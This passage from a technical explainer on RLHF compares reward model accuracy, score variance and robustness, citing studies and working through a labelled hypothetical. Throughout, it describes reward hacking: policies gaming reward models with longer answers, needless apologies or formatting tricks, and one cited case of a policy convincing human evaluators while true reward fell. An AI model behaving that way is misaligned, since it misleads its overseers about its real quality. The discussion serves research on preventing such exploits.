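Real errors are less orderly. To see how well accuracy predicts results, the same study trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The outcome was the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. (The paper calls this ratio a measure of regret, but by its formula a higher value means a better policy.)

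Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this outcome at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. Accuracy explained about 57% of the variation for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent combinations would. With one gold model, the gold reward barely fell under heavy best-of-n optimization, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

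### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart scores are as well as their order. In the simplest methods, each sampled response's weight in the update is its score minus the average score for that prompt. Suppose a policy usually gives one of four answers, and a reward model ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The weights are at most 0.015, so the policy hardly changes. Rescaling all scores would help if they were small everywhere, but not if the reward model gives much higher or lower scores to responses that this policy almost never writes, because the overall range of scores is then already wide.

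*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(score variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is taken over the initial policy's responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If hardening cuts the standard deviation of those scores to a quarter, the variance falls sixteenfold and this minimum time grows 2.5-fold. Accuracy does not appear in the bound. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response, shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model succeeds by giving one good response a far higher score than anything else.

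The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. They put all of them on the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
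|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall.

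After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback, and 0.94 with an average of accuracy and variance. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the coefficients rest on about six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The researchers also point out that the relationship changes with the models compared.

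High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every initial policy. Training against it raised its own score the most, but the gold reward did not rise to match. Which of the four reward models worked best also depended on the initial policy.

### When moderately accurate reward models came out ahead

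In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that too much reward model accuracy leads to overfitting. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved many versions of each reward model, after between 2 and 5,730 training steps. The best policies came from moderately accurate versions.

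The evidence for this explanation is thin. An overfitted reward model should lose accuracy on test data, but these versions had the highest test accuracy. The evaluation is a bigger problem, because the three other reward models used to evaluate the policies were hardly more accurate than the most accurate versions used in training. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, compared with 69%, 77% and 70% for the versions used in training.

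A result like this would also be likely by chance, because if ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold, which largely prevented the heavy optimization that makes reward model errors most damaging. Score variance only partly explains their results. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality.

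Reward models that are similarly accurate can produce policies of different quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, that performed similarly on preference tests, but training with the larger one produced clearly better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that using a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily improve the policy's result on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable.

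### Evidence that accuracy helps

Accuracy predicts results best when the reward model only has to choose among existing responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven test suites, covering math, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This fits the proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is little help in predicting which of two models one point apart will give better results.

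Malik and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Every reasonably matched reward model with a RewardBench 2 score between 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to about 60, so a difference of almost 19 points in benchmark accuracy had little effect. A drop of one or two points from hardening would not have shown up in these results. But they reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which hides any decline from overoptimization later in a run.

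Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO because they were built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used in policy training. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. Frick and colleagues, who built the PPE benchmark in 2024, had also trained policies to see what benchmark scores predict, and had tested correctness separately from human preference.

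A better-matched benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same kind of initial policy that Malik and colleagues used. Accuracy on the study's own cultural benchmark explained over 60% of the variation in how well the trained policies did, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark.

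Correcting errors in the training labels also led to policies that scored better on safety tests. In *CleanRM* (2026), a policy trained with an ordinary reward model scored 0.665 on HarmBench, a safety test. With SelectiveRM, an existing method for handling noisy labels, it scored 0.727, and the paper's own method scored higher still. All the correction methods raised safety scores on three tests and for two policies. Safety scores can rise because a policy refuses more requests, so these results don't show that the policies became more helpful.

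### Why the findings differ

The amount of optimization explains much of the disagreement. Best-of-n with a small n chooses among responses the policy already gives, so it depends on ranking ordinary responses correctly. Early in reinforcement learning, the spread of the reward model's scores determines how fast the policy improves, and many reward models are accurate enough. Later, the policy reaches responses that were rare at the start, and whether quality keeps rising depends on how well the reward model scores them.

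Which response pairs matter most depends on how the reward model is used. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling response best predicted PPO results. A hardened model that loses accuracy only between middling and poor responses may still be a good choice for long training, but one that can no longer distinguish top responses from middling ones may not be, even if its overall accuracy is higher.

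The source of the responses also matters. In the table above, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was 13 points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the one trained only on the policy's responses, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's responses. Policies trained with reward models like this tended to perform poorly and exploit them. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that testing on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve predictions. Its policies all started from the same model and its reward models differed only in label noise, so there was less mismatch to detect.

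Researchers have tried to make the accuracy measure account for these differences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* weights each wrong ranking by how much it harms policy training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict policy quality better than its average results do.

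The training method also changes how much accuracy matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) plotted policy win rate against reward model accuracy for three complete training pipelines. They compared a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes large policy gradients and so steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward model's score. They expect such peaks to be exploits, since a small change in a response should rarely change its quality much.

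Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty most clearly with the less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, it did slightly worse than reference resets, a method that periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference with the current policy. So a better training method may make up for some lost accuracy. But the plot has only three reward models, and each pipeline had its own initial policy, so accuracy was not the only difference between them.

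### A procedure for choosing the hardening strength

1. **Fix the use.** Decide whether the reward model will rank existing responses, select among n samples or train a policy, and how large n or the KL divergence will be. For policy training, start from the same base model as the policy and use similar prompts.

2. **Set a tolerated loss for each category.** The noise formula gives a starting point. A developer willing to lose 5% of the possible gain in math can accept a drop of about 1.5 points there. Losses that disappear when careful raters rejudge the pairs shouldn't count. The limit can be looser for long training, where hardening has more to offer, but should stay tight wherever a single bad answer is costly.

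3. **Train at several strengths, including zero.** Space the strengths widely, as Tamber and colleagues did. Measure accuracy by category, the success rate of a fresh attack, and the spread of scores on the policy's own responses.

4. **Discard dominated models.** A model is dominated if another is at least as accurate in every category and at least as hard to exploit, and better in some respect. The differences should be larger than the measurement error, or a good model may be thrown out by chance.

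5. **Train short policies on the rest.** These runs show whether each reward model can teach this policy anything. They usually end before overoptimization begins, so they can't show which reward model will hold up longest. For best-of-n, no training is needed.

6. **Choose by gold reward at the intended amount of optimization.** Take the remaining candidates to the full KL divergence or the full n and compare them there. Check the gold reward by category too. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, accuracy on math prompts predicted best-of-n results on math fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.61) but PPO results hardly at all (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

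### A hypothetical choice among four strengths

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains reward models at strengths 0 to 3 and measures gains in gold reward, using the standard deviation of gold reward across the initial policy's responses as the unit. The best-of-4 gains come from the noise formula. The training gains follow the reinforcement learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with α = 0.75 and β = 0.32 at strength 0, α = 0.70 and β = 0.25 at strength 1, and α = 0.66 and β = 0.20 at strength 2.

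| Strength | Accuracy | Attack success | Gain, best-of-4 | Gain, short training (KL 4) | Gain, long training (KL 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 80% | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 74.5% | 55% | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 73.5% | 30% | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 32% | 0.61 | not trained | not trained |

Strength 3 is less accurate than strength 2 and no harder to exploit, so the developer drops it before training any policies. For best-of-4, the ordinary reward model is the best choice, because hardening removes flaws that affect responses the initial policy rarely gives, and four samples seldom include such a response.

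For long training, strength 2 is clearly best. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model peaks at a KL divergence of about 15 and has lost almost all of its gain by 100. This decline doesn't appear in the short runs, where the ordinary model leads by 0.02. Detecting a lead that small reliably would take nearly 20,000 prompts if the difference on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1.

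Two such curves cross where

log d = (α₀ − α₂)/(β₀ − β₂),

with d the square root of the KL divergence. For strengths 0 and 2 this gives a KL divergence of about 4.5. Below it the ordinary reward model is better, and above it the hardened one is. A developer who has fitted both curves can use this formula to see how far the intended use is from the crossing point.

Using strength 2 for best-of-4 loses 0.04, or 5% of the gain, while using strength 0 for long training loses 1.86. A developer who doesn't know how others will use a reward model would therefore do better to harden it in this case. Leaving it unhardened could be better if the ordinary model were less exploitable or the hardening method did more damage.

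### Signs that the choice has gone wrong

If neither the reward model's score nor the gold reward rises during training, the reward model's scores may differ too little between responses for the policy to learn from them. A developer can easily mistake this for robustness, because the gold reward doesn't fall either. To check, the developer can put the ordinary and hardened models' scores on the same scale using a broad set of responses, then compare how much each model's scores vary among the policy's responses to one prompt. If the hardened model's scores vary much less, it has lost distinctions that the policy needs. If they vary about as much, the learning rate or KL penalty is a more likely cause.

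**Hardening can make a reward model give low scores to unusual but good answers.** Pessimistic scoring is especially prone to this, but any hardening that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious can have the same effect. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 tests something similar. It asks questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. Developers can write similar tests, such as pairing a correct proof that uses an uncommon method with a flawed proof that uses the standard one. If a policy's answers become more alike during training while the gold reward stalls, this problem may be the cause.

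If the gold judge shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, its scores will lead to too little hardening. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is often used for both training and evaluation, so failures in the two tend to coincide. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which the policy learned to convince human evaluators, who saw an improvement of 9.4 points after RLHF even though the true reward fell by 1.8.

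Using people as judges therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison. Answer keys are better where they exist. Where they don't, the developer can repeat the comparison with a judge from another model family, or with answers matched for length and formatting. If a different hardening strength then performs best, the first judge was probably rewarding the same cues as the reward model.

### Hardening the reward model or limiting the policy

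A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and use a stronger KL penalty or stop training earlier. This often works, and it doesn't reduce the reward model's agreement with human preferences. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions, its win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization.

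Their math experiments used two kinds of reward and show what such limits can and can't do. One reward was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a small language model judge that saw the correct answer but could still be fooled by odd brackets and tags. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
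|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the exploitable judge, the KL penalty kept the larger policy from failing almost completely. With the rule, the smaller policy did 8 points worse with the penalty, because the penalty also held back real improvement. The larger policy did better with the rule and no penalty than with the judge and either kind of limit. The rule is both more accurate and harder to exploit than the judge, so this comparison doesn't show how much robustness alone helped. It does show that limiting the policy may recover only part of what a better reward would give.

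A KL penalty is poor at suppressing exploits that are already common in the initial policy's responses. Suppose 10% of those responses contain a needless apology, and the reward model adds 3 points for it. Under the earlier exp(score/β) formula for the best policy, practically every response will contain one at β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used. Keeping the share below 20% would require a β of at least 3.7. A β that high would equally limit a real improvement of the same size and frequency, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves. If hardening the reward model removes the 3 points, apologies stay at 10% for any β.

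Limiting the policy makes more sense for rare exploits, such as optimized gibberish. Training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples, and a short run may end before the policy samples one of these exploits. Hardening the reward model against all of them would be difficult and might lower its accuracy for little benefit.

Early stopping requires measuring the gold reward during training, and even then it can only reach the peak that the reward model allows. In the hypothetical above, stopping the ordinary model's policy at its peak gives a gain of 1.23, far better than 0.13 but well below the 1.99 from strength 2. That peak comes at a KL divergence of 15, where strength 2 already gives 1.50. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, which suggests that the penalty has the same limit.

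Tamber and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. Hardening the reward model led to better policies, but doubling the KL penalty did not. The penalty might have helped more on a longer run, where there would have been more overoptimization to prevent.

The approach that takes the least work is to tune the KL penalty and stopping point for the ordinary reward model first, and to harden the reward model only if the best resulting policy isn't good enough or keeps exploiting a common cue. A hardened model then needs its own tuning, because a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation of the ordinary model may hold the policy back long before it has improved as much as it can with the hardened one.
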